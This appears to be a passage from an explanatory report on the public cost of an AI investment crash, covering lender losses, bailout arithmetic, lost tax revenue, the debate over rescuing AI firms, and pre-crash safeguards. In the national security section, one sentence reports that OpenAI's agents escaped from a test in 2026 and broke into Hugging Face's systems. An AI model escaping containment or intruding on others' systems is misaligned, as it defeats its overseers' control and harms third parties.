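| Share that defaults, d | 20% | Assumption |
| Share that lenders recover, R | 40% | The usual assumption in credit markets |
| Share of the loss at protected firms, q | 40% | Assumption |
| Losses the state covers for each dollar of AI losses at those firms, s | 2 | Assumption |

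The loss to lenders is

L = D × d × (1 − R) = 1,500 × 0.2 × 0.6 = $180 billion

Hyperscalers owe roughly half of the debt and would probably keep paying, so a default rate of 20% overall would mean that about 40% of everyone else's debt defaults. Even then, the loss on the debt is less than 1% of what households lose on shares, though it would fall mainly on the holders of the riskier debt.

### Case 3: financial firms fail and the state steps in

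The third case assumes that 40% of the AI debt losses fall on firms whose customers the state protects, mainly banks and life insurers. The cost of the rescue is

T = L × q × s = 180 × 0.4 × 2 = $144 billion

The last input, s, is the amount the state pays for each dollar a firm loses on AI debt. It is below 1 if the firm's shareholders and levies on its competitors cover part of the loss. It is above 1 if the firm has also lost money on mortgages, car loans and offices during the recession, because a government cannot rescue only the AI part of a bank. A value of 2 means that for each dollar of AI losses, the state covers that dollar and one dollar of other losses. Other investors still bear the remaining $108 billion of losses on AI debt.

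The $144 billion is a final loss after repayments, as is the $31 billion for TARP. The government would have to commit much more than that at the start.

Some of this cost would remain even if the government refused to rescue companies. In *After the AI Bubble Crashes*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) opposes bailouts of AI companies and their financiers, but he calls many state guarantee funds for insurance customers "grossly inadequate". He wants the federal government to make sure that most annuities are paid in full even if the insurers go bankrupt.

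The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input | Low value | Cost of rescue | High value | Cost of rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI debt | $1.1 trillion | $106 billion | $3 trillion | $288 billion |
| Default rate | 10% | $72 billion | 50% | $360 billion |
| Recovery rate | 60% | $96 billion | 20% | $192 billion |
| Share at protected firms | 20% | $72 billion | 60% | $216 billion |
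| Losses covered per dollar of AI losses | 0.5 | $36 billion | 10 | $720 billion |

The high value for debt assumes that companies end up owing half of the $3 trillion in leases, contracts and guarantees that the Fed counted.

Doubling the debt, the default rate, the share at protected firms or s would double the cost, but s affects the result most because it has the widest plausible range. That input depends on how far a panic spreads and what officials decide to cover. Lucas estimated that the 2008 rescues cost 3.5% of GDP, which would be about $1.1 trillion today. With the other inputs at their central values, the cost would reach that figure only if the state covered about $16 for every dollar that protected firms lost on AI debt.

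### Why tax receipts fall so much after a crash

A crash can also reduce ordinary tax revenue, which debates about bailouts often leave out. Suppose an investor paid $100,000 for shares now worth $300,000. If they sell, they have a gain of $200,000 and, at a rate of 20%, owe $40,000 in tax. If the price halves first, the gain is only $50,000 and the tax $10,000, so a 50% fall in the price cuts the tax by 75%. GDP does not include such gains, so tax receipts can fall much faster than the economy shrinks.

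Falling share prices also reduce wages. Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, estimate that a 20% rise in share prices raises the country's total wage bill by at least 1.7% unless the central bank counteracts it. If the effect is proportional and also holds for falls, halving share prices would cut total wages by more than 4%. Payroll taxes raised $1,748 billion in 2025, so this would reduce payroll tax revenue alone by about $74 billion a year.

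Federal receipts fell 12%, from $2,025 billion in 2000 to $1,782 billion in 2003, according to *The Budget and Economic Outlook* from the Congressional Budget Office. The table shows receipts and spending as a percentage of GDP around both crashes, using data from *The FY2027 President's Budget in Historical Context* (2026) from the Congressional Research Service.

| Percentage of GDP | 2000 | 2004 | 2007 | 2009 |
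|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal receipts | 20.0 | 15.6 | 18.0 | 14.5 |
| Individual income tax | 9.9 | 6.7 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Corporate income tax | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Federal spending | 17.7 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 24.3 |

The dot-com crash caused only part of the fall in income tax after 2000, because Congress also cut taxes in 2001 and 2003. Seibert (2008), in *Sources of the Growth and Decline in Individual Income Tax Revenues*, found that the income tax people owed fell by 2.9 percentage points of GDP between 2000 and 2004. Without the new laws, it would still have fallen by about 1.5 points, and lower capital gains explain 42% of that smaller fall.

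In the two years after 2007, receipts fell by 3.4 points and spending rose by 5.2. Part of both changes was deliberate, since Congress cut taxes and spent money to fight the recession, and the rescues added to spending. But much of the rest was automatic. Spending on unemployment benefits, for example, rose from about $33 billion in 2007 to about $120 billion in 2009.

### Lost taxes and extra benefits in the three cases

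The cost to the ordinary budget is

B = n × Y × (t + 0.175 × g + b)

where n is the number of years, Y is GDP, t is the fall in receipts as a share of GDP, g is the share of GDP lost to the recession and b is the rise in benefit spending as a share of GDP. The 0.175 is there because CBO expects federal revenues of $5.6 trillion in 2026, or 17.5% of GDP.

| Input | Cases 1 and 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|
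| Years | 3 | 3 |
| GDP | $32 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Fall in receipts as a share of GDP | 1 point | 2 points |
| GDP lost to the recession | 2% | 4% |
| Rise in benefits as a share of GDP | 0.25 points | 0.6 points |
| Cost per year | $512 billion | $1,056 billion |
| Total cost | $1.54 trillion | $3.17 trillion |

The first two cases use a smaller fall in receipts than Seibert's 1.5 points because that gap opened gradually. Case 3 uses a smaller fall than the one after 2007, to exclude the effect of deliberate tax cuts.

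The estimate depends most on how far receipts fall as a share of GDP. An extra one-point fall for three years costs $960 billion, while losing an extra one per cent of GDP costs $168 billion. If the slump lasted five years instead of three, the first case would cost $2.56 trillion. In *After the Bubble Bursts*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) says a burst AI bubble would "almost surely" cause a recession, and he expects several years of high unemployment to follow.

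The next table keeps the losses of savers and the Treasury apart.

| Case | Savers: shares | Savers: AI debt | Treasury: rescues | Treasury: taxes and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shares halve | $25.5 trillion | Nothing | Nothing | $1.54 trillion |
| 2. A fifth of AI debt also defaults | $25.5 trillion | $180 billion | Nothing | $1.54 trillion |
| 3. Financial firms also fail | $25.5 trillion | $108 billion | $144 billion | $3.17 trillion |

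Adding up the figures in a row would count some losses twice. A saver whose investment gain disappears no longer owes tax on it, so part of the Treasury's loss is already included in the saver's loss.

In the third case, lost taxes and extra benefits cost about 22 times as much as the rescue. Even if the state covered $10 for each dollar of AI losses, the rescue would cost less than one year of the budget shortfall. A rescue that prevented a deep recession could therefore pay for itself, but one that only spared investors their losses would add to the public cost.

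### How much of the tax loss is a lost windfall?

The government has already benefited from the boom. Individual income taxes brought in $163 billion more in fiscal year 2025 than CBO had forecast in June 2024 (CBO 2026). The value of the companies in the S&P 500 rose 30% between that forecast and the end of the fiscal year, which probably explains part of the extra revenue. A crash would take such windfalls away, so the Treasury's loss is smaller when measured against a world without the boom.

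The government now plans its budget around higher asset prices. The February 2026 forecast assumed more revenue from capital gains because assets had risen in value, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. If prices fell, the government would have the same spending plans but less revenue than forecast.

Evidence of a shortfall will come late because people pay most of the tax on capital gains in the fiscal year after they sell. The falls of autumn 2026 would therefore show up mainly from spring 2027. Income taxes that people pay directly, rather than through their employers, were already 36% lower in October 2026 than a year earlier, but for a different reason. The October 2025 figure was unusually high because Californians affected by wildfires had been allowed to pay late, according to *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit* (Lawder, 2026).

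If data centre construction ended, the Treasury would also recover some money at first. Companies can deduct the full cost of equipment immediately, so a profitable hyperscaler that bought $100 billion less equipment would lose that deduction and pay about $21 billion more tax that year. This would be a one-time gain for the Treasury.

States would have a harder time than the federal government. California relies heavily on capital gains taxes, and most states have to balance their budgets, so they would need to cut services or raise taxes during the recession.

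The federal government can borrow, but it would start from a weaker position than before. Its deficit was about 6.2% of GDP in the 2026 fiscal year. The first case would raise that to 7.8% and the third to 9.5%, not counting rescues or any new spending to revive the economy. Federal debt is now about 100% of GDP. It was 34% when the dot-com bubble burst and 35% when the 2008 crisis began, according to a budget watchdog's report described in Fortune (2026).

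Baker is less worried because a country that prints its own money can keep spending until it causes inflation, which is less likely in a slump, when workers and factories are idle. This argument is weaker in 2026 because inflation is already a problem.

Official forecasts do not cover anything as severe as these cases. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* describes four scenarios that would each add between $166 billion and $379 billion to deficits over ten years. The first case costs several times as much in only three years because it simulates a crash, while CBO's scenarios vary the agency's normal forecast.

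AI success would improve the budget less than a crash would damage it, at least at first. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) estimates that rapid growth from AI could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion by 2030. The gain is limited partly because more of the income could go to investors than to workers.

### Why published estimates of the losses differ

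Published estimates of the loss on shares range from $10 trillion, by Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, to $40 trillion, by Baker. A crash like the dot-com one would cut households' net worth by 8%, or about $14 trillion, according to The Economist's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark*.

| Estimate | Value of shares before the fall | Fall in prices | Loss |
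|---|---|---|---|
| Bivens | $40 trillion, households only | 25% | $10 trillion |
| Econbrowser | $51 trillion, including mutual funds | 26% | About $13 trillion |
| The Economist | 21% of household wealth | About 38%, from its other figures | About $14 trillion |
| Gopinath | Not given | As in the dot-com crash | More than $20 trillion |
| Case 1 | $51 trillion, including mutual funds | 50% | $25.5 trillion |
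| Baker | $80 trillion, all owners | 50% | $40 trillion |

Baker's estimate of the loss is four times as large as Bivens's because he starts with twice as much wealth and assumes twice as large a fall. His $80 trillion is the whole American market, including shares that foreigners own. Both expect the price-earnings ratio to return to normal, which Baker takes to be its historical average. Bivens uses a level slightly above the average for 1989 to 2019, when shares were usually more expensive. He goes above that average because interest rates are lower today than they were on average in those years.

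Estimates that use the dot-com crash as a benchmark also differ. Econbrowser uses a fall of 26%, about half the S&P 500's drop from its 2000 peak to its 2002 low. Gopinath's figure for the same kind of crash is over 50% higher.

The estimates differ even more on household spending. Bivens assumes that people spend two cents less a year for each dollar they lose, which would reduce spending by $200 billion. Baker assumes three cents and a loss of $30 trillion to $40 trillion, which would reduce it by $900 billion to $1.2 trillion. His estimate is probably too high, because foreign shareholders' losses do little to reduce American spending. Applying his three cents to the household loss in the first case gives a reduction of $765 billion.

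Estimates of lost investment vary just as widely. In *The AI Bubble and Government Debt*, Baker (2026) estimated that a crash could wipe out $430 billion of investment a year, or 1.6% of GDP, counting data centres and most of the growth in computer and software spending since 2023. Two months later, in November, Baker put the loss at close to $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of GDP. The smaller figure is the better guide to lost tax revenue, because the larger one includes a lot of imported equipment.

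## Should governments rescue AI companies, or rule it out in advance?

Hardly anyone openly calls for a bailout of AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, the White House's former AI adviser, progressive Democrats and conservative commentators have all rejected one. People disagree more about whether the government should help the banks, insurers and funds that lent to the industry. A government that promises in calm times not to rescue anyone may also break that promise in a crisis.

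### What OpenAI and the administration said

OpenAI asked for public support before its finance chief used the word "backstop". In a letter to the White House science office on 27 October 2025, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, said he wanted Congress to extend the 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers, data centres and grid equipment. He also asked for grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers of supplies such as transformers and copper, to help them compete with China.

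The tax credit would have been worth more to AI companies. Lehane put investment in OpenAI's Stargate data centres at over $400 billion in three years. If all of it had qualified, the credit would have cost about $140 billion. By Block's definition, the credit would have been a subsidy rather than a bailout, because healthy companies could have claimed it too.

On 5 November OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, went further in an interview with The Wall Street Journal. She said the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps government for help with the cost of chips, beginning with "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", according to the transcript in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm* (2025). When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied "Exactly", an answer Senator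 Elizabeth Warren (2026) later cited in a letter to the company.

Friar said a guarantee would make borrowing cheaper and let a company borrow more against the same assets. If a company bought $10 billion of chips, lenders might advance $6 billion at 9% interest without a guarantee, or $8.5 billion at 5% with one. With the guarantee, the company would put in only $1.5 billion of its own money and pay less interest on a larger loan. If the company soon failed and the chips sold for $3 billion, the total loss would be $7 billion in either case, but the guarantee would change who bore it.

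| Who loses | Without a guarantee | With a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The company's owners | $4 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Lenders | $3 billion | Nothing |
| Taxpayers | Nothing | $5.5 billion |

Friar withdrew the remark the same evening. "I used the word 'backstop' and it muddied the point," she wrote, according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that it had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories. He added that if OpenAI failed, "the ecosystem and economy would be fine", according to techpartner.news' *OpenAI does not 'want government guarantees' for massive AI data center buildout*.

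Altman's denial fits the October letter better than it fits Friar's interview. In that letter, Lehane requested guarantees for manufacturers but only the tax credit for data centres. Warren was wrong to tell the White House, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), that OpenAI had asked for guarantees that could prop up its own data centres. But she was right that Altman had ruled out only help specific to OpenAI, not guarantees for the whole industry. Such guarantees would benefit OpenAI more than almost any other company.

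David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, rejected a federal bailout on 6 November. He wrote that the United States had at least five leading AI developers and "if one fails, others will take its place", according to Stocktwits' *No Federal Bailout for AI, Says David Sacks*. On 24 November he warned that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession. The AI critic Gary Marcus interpreted this as preparation for a bailout in *A tale of two AI capitalisms*. Sacks replied that he was "puzzled" by this interpretation and still opposed a bailout, according to Stocktwits' *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts*.

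The two positions are consistent, since a person can fear a recession and still oppose a bailout. But Sacks's argument that another company would take over works only if one developer fails because of its own mistakes. If customers everywhere spend less on AI than expected, all five could run short of money at the same time.

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would not become a "liability shield" for AI developers (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). He was talking about legal responsibility for harm that AI systems cause, so this was not a promise to refuse developers a financial rescue. A developer could be fully liable for such harm and still receive a government loan.

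### Opponents on the left and the right

The most formal rejection of a bailout is a resolution that Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced on 29 October 2026 with Maxine Waters and 11 other House Democrats. *Expressing the sense of the House of Representatives that Congress must refuse* (Casar, 2026) opposes emergency Fed loans, capital injections and debt guarantees for insolvent AI companies and for "financial firms with exposure" to AI. AI companies would instead go through ordinary bankruptcy, and executives who had broken the law or taken excessive risks would have to return their gains.

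The wording on financial firms is very broad, because nearly every large bank has some exposure to AI and the text does not clearly limit the ban to insolvent banks. This matters little for now because the measure is non-binding, as Luckey (2026) explains in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*. But it could become a model for a binding law. Waters is likely to chair the House Financial Services Committee from January, according to Manríquez (2026) in *‘Let Them Fail’*.

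Some conservatives agree with the sponsors for different reasons. *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (Bolt, 2026) urges Republicans to adopt the same position on free-market grounds. *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) argues that technology companies have little in common with banks and that failure is a normal part of Silicon Valley.

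The Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group, takes the strictest position. On 20 November 2026, Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, called on Democrats to refuse the industry public money "under any circumstance". Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, give a political reason, arguing that the Obama administration suffered for years because voters believed it had rescued bankers and left everyone else to cope alone. Their argument may be good advice for a party, but it does not show that a rescue would do more economic harm than good.

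Sarah Myers West, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that a bailout had "arguably already begun" (*AI and the American Dream*). Her examples include federal land for data centres, partnerships that open national laboratories' data to companies, and government help in selling American AI abroad. Most of these are subsidies rather than rescues, because the companies were not in distress when they received them. Her warning about retirement accounts is more persuasive. Funds that struggle to repay their existing investors could use workers' savings to do so, which would move losses to the public without any government spending.

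People who want to keep the option of a rescue are mostly thinking of banks. Three officials who managed the 2008 crisis, Ben Bernanke, Timothy Geithner and Henry Paulson, argued in a 2019 book that Congress had taken away emergency powers the country would need again. Warren is also open to support for industries beyond banking. She calls loan guarantees "important tools" for critical industries, as long as executives and investors do not keep all the gains while taxpayers carry the risk.

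### The case for a rescue, and the replies

The fullest account of the arguments for a rescue is in the Open Markets Institute report by the lawyer Matthew Scherer, who opposes one. He sorts the usual arguments for bailouts into importance and worthiness. A company is important if its failure would badly hurt the economy, national security or other companies. It is worthy if it is sound but short of cash, or if it is the innocent victim of events it could not foresee.

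AI companies would find it hard to claim innocence. Scherer contrasts such claims with those of small businesses in the pandemic, which neither caused it nor could have foreseen it. It would be harder to judge whether AI companies were solvent. A neocloud might owe $6 billion and own data centres that would fetch only $5 billion in a panic. A loan could save the company at no cost to taxpayers if the centres' future income is worth $8 billion, but would only delay its failure if that income is worth $4 billion. Officials would have to guess, and the company would have every reason to sound confident. Many executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman insisted to the end that their firms were solvent.

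#### Contagion

The contagion argument for rescuing a few AI companies early is that it is cheap and may spare the government from having to save the insurers and banks that lent to them. Scherer replies that the government can protect those lenders without protecting the AI companies.

The arithmetic supports him. In the worked case, where a fifth of AI debt defaults, if the government covered all the lenders' losses, $108 billion of the rescue money would go to investors who could bear the losses themselves. The rescue would also do nothing about banks' losses on car loans and offices.

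Defenders of an early rescue can answer that officials may not know in time which lenders are in danger. In 2008 officials misjudged the effects Lehman's failure would have within days. This objection is serious, but better information about lenders would address it and cost much less than paying every borrower's debts.

#### National security

One argument for a rescue is that if American AI companies collapsed, China would take the lead in a technology that armies and intelligence services need. Scherer responds that generative AI is too unreliable for life-or-death decisions. He cites Pentagon-sponsored tests from 2023 and 2024 that exposed biases and errors, and war games in which Army War College strategists found that commanders relied too heavily on flawed AI advice.

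Later events have undercut this part of his report. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, so AI plainly matters for cyberwarfare. Scherer also notes that the American military has used a system built on Anthropic's Claude to rank targets, although he treats this as a warning.

A stronger objection is that a country can keep a technology while its investors lose money. Baker points out that in 2026 Chinese AI was gaining world market share even as the country's AI stocks fell by 40%. An American developer's chips, models and many of its staff would remain after a bankruptcy, and the government could hire the company or block its sale to a foreign buyer.

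Defenders of a rescue could reply that a chaotic collapse might drive staff away and leave the models poorly guarded. That risk would justify paying for security and a small group of essential staff, but not repaying everyone who had lent money for data centres.

#### Jobs

AI companies employ few people for their size. Scherer counts about 230,000 employees at Nvidia and Alphabet together, fewer than General Motors had in 2008. OpenAI has roughly 4,000 and CoreWeave 2,200. The people most at risk are those who build the data centres. Lehane's letter included an estimate that OpenAI's plans alone would need about 20% of existing American workers in skilled trades such as specialised electricians and mechanics. If that is roughly right, a sudden halt in construction would put many of them out of work.

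To keep those jobs going, however, the government would have to pay for more data centres that customers did not want. Baker would rather let the companies fail and replace the lost demand with public spending on education, health care and childcare. Epstein, the economist who likened the boom to 2008, favours a similar response. Neither plan would help at once, because electricians would need time to retrain as nurses, and governments need time to design and approve building projects. Even so, paying the same workers to do work that people need seems better than paying them to build more unwanted data centres.

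#### Useful assets

Many businesses depend on cloud services run by the same companies that run AI. Scherer recalls that in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled some 8.5 million computers and disrupted airports, courts and hospitals. A cloud company that suddenly switched off its servers could do similar damage.

However, companies normally keep operating during bankruptcy, as WorldCom did with its network after it collapsed in 2002. The danger is greater for AI because chips lose value while creditors argue, and customers may leave a provider whose future is uncertain. A creditor who receives a data centre after three years may find it full of nearly worthless equipment. This is the best argument for government involvement, but it supports a fast bankruptcy and perhaps a short-term loan, not protection for shareholders.

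### Why a promise never to rescue is hard to believe

A lender who expects a rescue charges less for risk. If p is the yearly chance of default, R is the share of the money that the lender would recover and g is the chance that the government would cover the rest, the extra interest the lender needs is roughly

s = p × (1 − R) × (1 − g)

Suppose a company has a 6% chance of defaulting each year, and lenders would recover 40% of their money if it did. If a rescue is ruled out, lenders need to charge an extra 3.6% a year to cover their expected losses. If they think there is a 50% chance of a rescue, they need only 1.8%. A company with $20 billion of debt then saves $360 million a year in interest, even though the government has promised and spent nothing.

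A government could remove this hidden subsidy by promising never to step in, but it would be tempted to break the promise. Suppose that in a crisis, a rescue would cost $50 billion and a refusal would cost the economy $120 billion. Suppose also that the chance of a crisis is 20% if lenders expect a rescue, because they take more risks, and 5% if they are sure none will come.

| Policy | Chance of a crisis | Cost if it happens | Expected cost |
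|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, as lenders expect | 20% | $50 billion | $10 billion |
| No rescue, and lenders believe it | 5% | $120 billion | $6 billion |
| No rescue, but lenders expected one | 20% | $120 billion | $24 billion |

Before a crisis, the government's best choice is to promise not to rescue AI companies, provided lenders believe it. Once a crisis has begun, the promise can no longer make anyone more careful. The government has to choose between paying $50 billion and losing $120 billion, so it pays. Lenders can predict this, so they ignore the promise. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the classic account of it in 1977.

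Lenders have good historical reasons to doubt a government that rules out rescues. By law, Fannie Mae's bonds had to state that the government did not guarantee them, yet investors rightly expected a rescue. Officials let Lehman fail partly because the public had been angry about the rescue of Bear Stearns, but they saved AIG within days. Even after Congress passed a law in 2010 to end bailouts, regulators protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank.

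Governments have sometimes refused to rescue failing companies, as with Drexel in 1990, and those refusals were easier because the damage seemed bearable. Preparing for an AI company's failure could make that damage bearable too. If preparation cut the cost of a failure in the example from $120 billion to $40 billion, refusal would be cheaper than rescue even in the middle of a crisis. Lenders would then have a reason to believe the government's promise not to rescue, and the expected cost would fall to $2 billion.

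Public anger can also help, because it makes a rescue more politically damaging. The Revolving Door Project's campaign may therefore do some good even if nobody can make its phrase "under any circumstance" binding. But anger did not stop Congress in 2008. The House voted down the bank rescue on 29 September, share prices plunged, and the House passed a revised version four days later.

### Measures to take before a crash

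Six kinds of preparation would reduce different losses, and all of them have costs.

| Measure | Loss it would reduce | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of commitments and final tenants | Savers' and insurers' losses on loans that only look unrelated | Reporting work, lost business secrets, and possible early selling |
| Limits on lending that depends on one AI company | Failures of banks and insurers, which could cost taxpayers and policyholders | Dearer loans, and more lending by private funds |
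| Bankruptcy plans | Value lost while a data centre stands idle | Yearly legal work, and shares instead of cash for some creditors |
| Public spending plans | Lost jobs and wages | Larger deficits, and inflation if the money arrives too late |
| Shares and strict conditions in return for help | Taxpayers' losses on a rescue | Companies may wait too long before asking |
| A legal ban on rescues | The cost of rescues, and risky lending that relies on them | A deeper crisis if losses spread |

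Disclosure is the cheapest of these. Warren asked OpenAI for the terms of each partnership and the sums due within twelve months. The dates matter because the company's $1.4 trillion of commitments over eight years averages $175 billion a year, but too many payments falling due in one year could ruin it. Savers would benefit if funds also had to name the company whose payments each loan ultimately depends on. Myers West notes that the state pension plans of New York and Pennsylvania have invested in a Blue Owl fund that helped finance data centres for Meta, whose shares the same savers may own through index funds. Disclosing bad news could make prices fall sooner, but a small early fall would do less harm than a panic.

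Limits on exposure would do more to protect taxpayers. American banks can generally lend no more than 15% of their capital to one borrower unless the loan has specially secure collateral. A bank with $100 billion of capital could lend $10 billion to each of five SPVs with the same tenant. Each loan would be within the limit, but if the tenant failed and the bank recovered 40%, it would lose $30 billion. If the limit applied to the tenant, the bank could lend only $15 billion in total and would lose at most $9 billion at the same recovery rate. Regulators already make banks add up some loans that share a source of repayment. A stricter rule would also have to apply to insurers and to banks' loans to private credit funds, or the same risk would build up there.

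Large banks already have to write "living wills", which are plans for their own bankruptcy, and the government could require similar plans from cloud companies and the biggest AI developers. A plan could name who would run the data centres, protect the models and keep customers' services going. Scherer also supports "speed bankruptcy" for financial firms, in which creditors take over an insolvent company at once. If a neocloud owed $20 billion and was worth $14 billion while operating but only $8 billion once its customers had left, a quick transfer would save its creditors $6 billion.

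Creditors would still lose $6 billion, and they would hold shares when some of them needed cash. The neocloud would also have to pay for electricity from its first day under new owners. In a panic, private lenders might refuse to lend it the money, as they did when General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, and the government might have to provide a loan. Such a loan can be fairly safe if the law requires it to be repaid before the old debts. This limited rescue would save the business but not its old owners.

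Bankruptcy plans should also specify in advance who may buy a failed company. Scherer shows that past rescues made big companies bigger. JPMorgan, for example, took over Bear Stearns, Washington Mutual and, in 2023, First Republic. In an AI crash, hyperscalers would probably be the buyers with the most cash. If a hyperscaler offered $14 billion for a neocloud and a smaller rival offered $10 billion, regulators who blocked the higher bid to preserve competition would cost the creditors $4 billion. Casar's resolution calls for bankruptcies that give priority to pension savers and do not concentrate power further, but these aims would conflict in a case like this.

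None of these measures would restore the wages of people who lost their jobs. Congress could prepare for job losses by approving projects and increases in unemployment benefits that would start automatically when unemployment rose by a set amount. Baker would not give public help to people whose retirement accounts had fallen, because they had chosen the risk and kept the earlier gains. That rule is reasonable for people who chose to buy AI shares, but it is harsher on workers whose employers put their savings into an index fund.

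Strict conditions would protect taxpayers if a government decided to rescue a company after all. Conditions on past rescues had large gaps. The 2008 bank rescue law banned new severance deals for senior executives but allowed existing ones, and the head of General Motors left with $20 million. AIG paid more than $165 million in bonuses months after its rescue. A law passed before a crisis could cancel such payments automatically, make creditors accept losses first and give the government most of the shares. If a rescued company were later worth $15 billion, an 80% stake would return $12 billion to taxpayers. Harsh terms might make executives hide trouble for longer, but they would also discourage companies from counting on a rescue.

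A complete ban is the riskiest measure. In the worst case calculated, it would save the $144 billion cost of rescuing banks and insurers, but the Treasury would lose more than that in taxes if the ban deepened the recession by one per cent of GDP for three years. A future Congress could also repeal the ban within days, so lenders might not believe it. A narrower law would be easier to keep, because a government could probably refuse to save OpenAI's investors but not refuse to protect people's bank deposits. Such a law could forbid loans, guarantees and share purchases that spare AI companies' owners and lenders their losses, while leaving deposit insurance and broad emergency lending in place.
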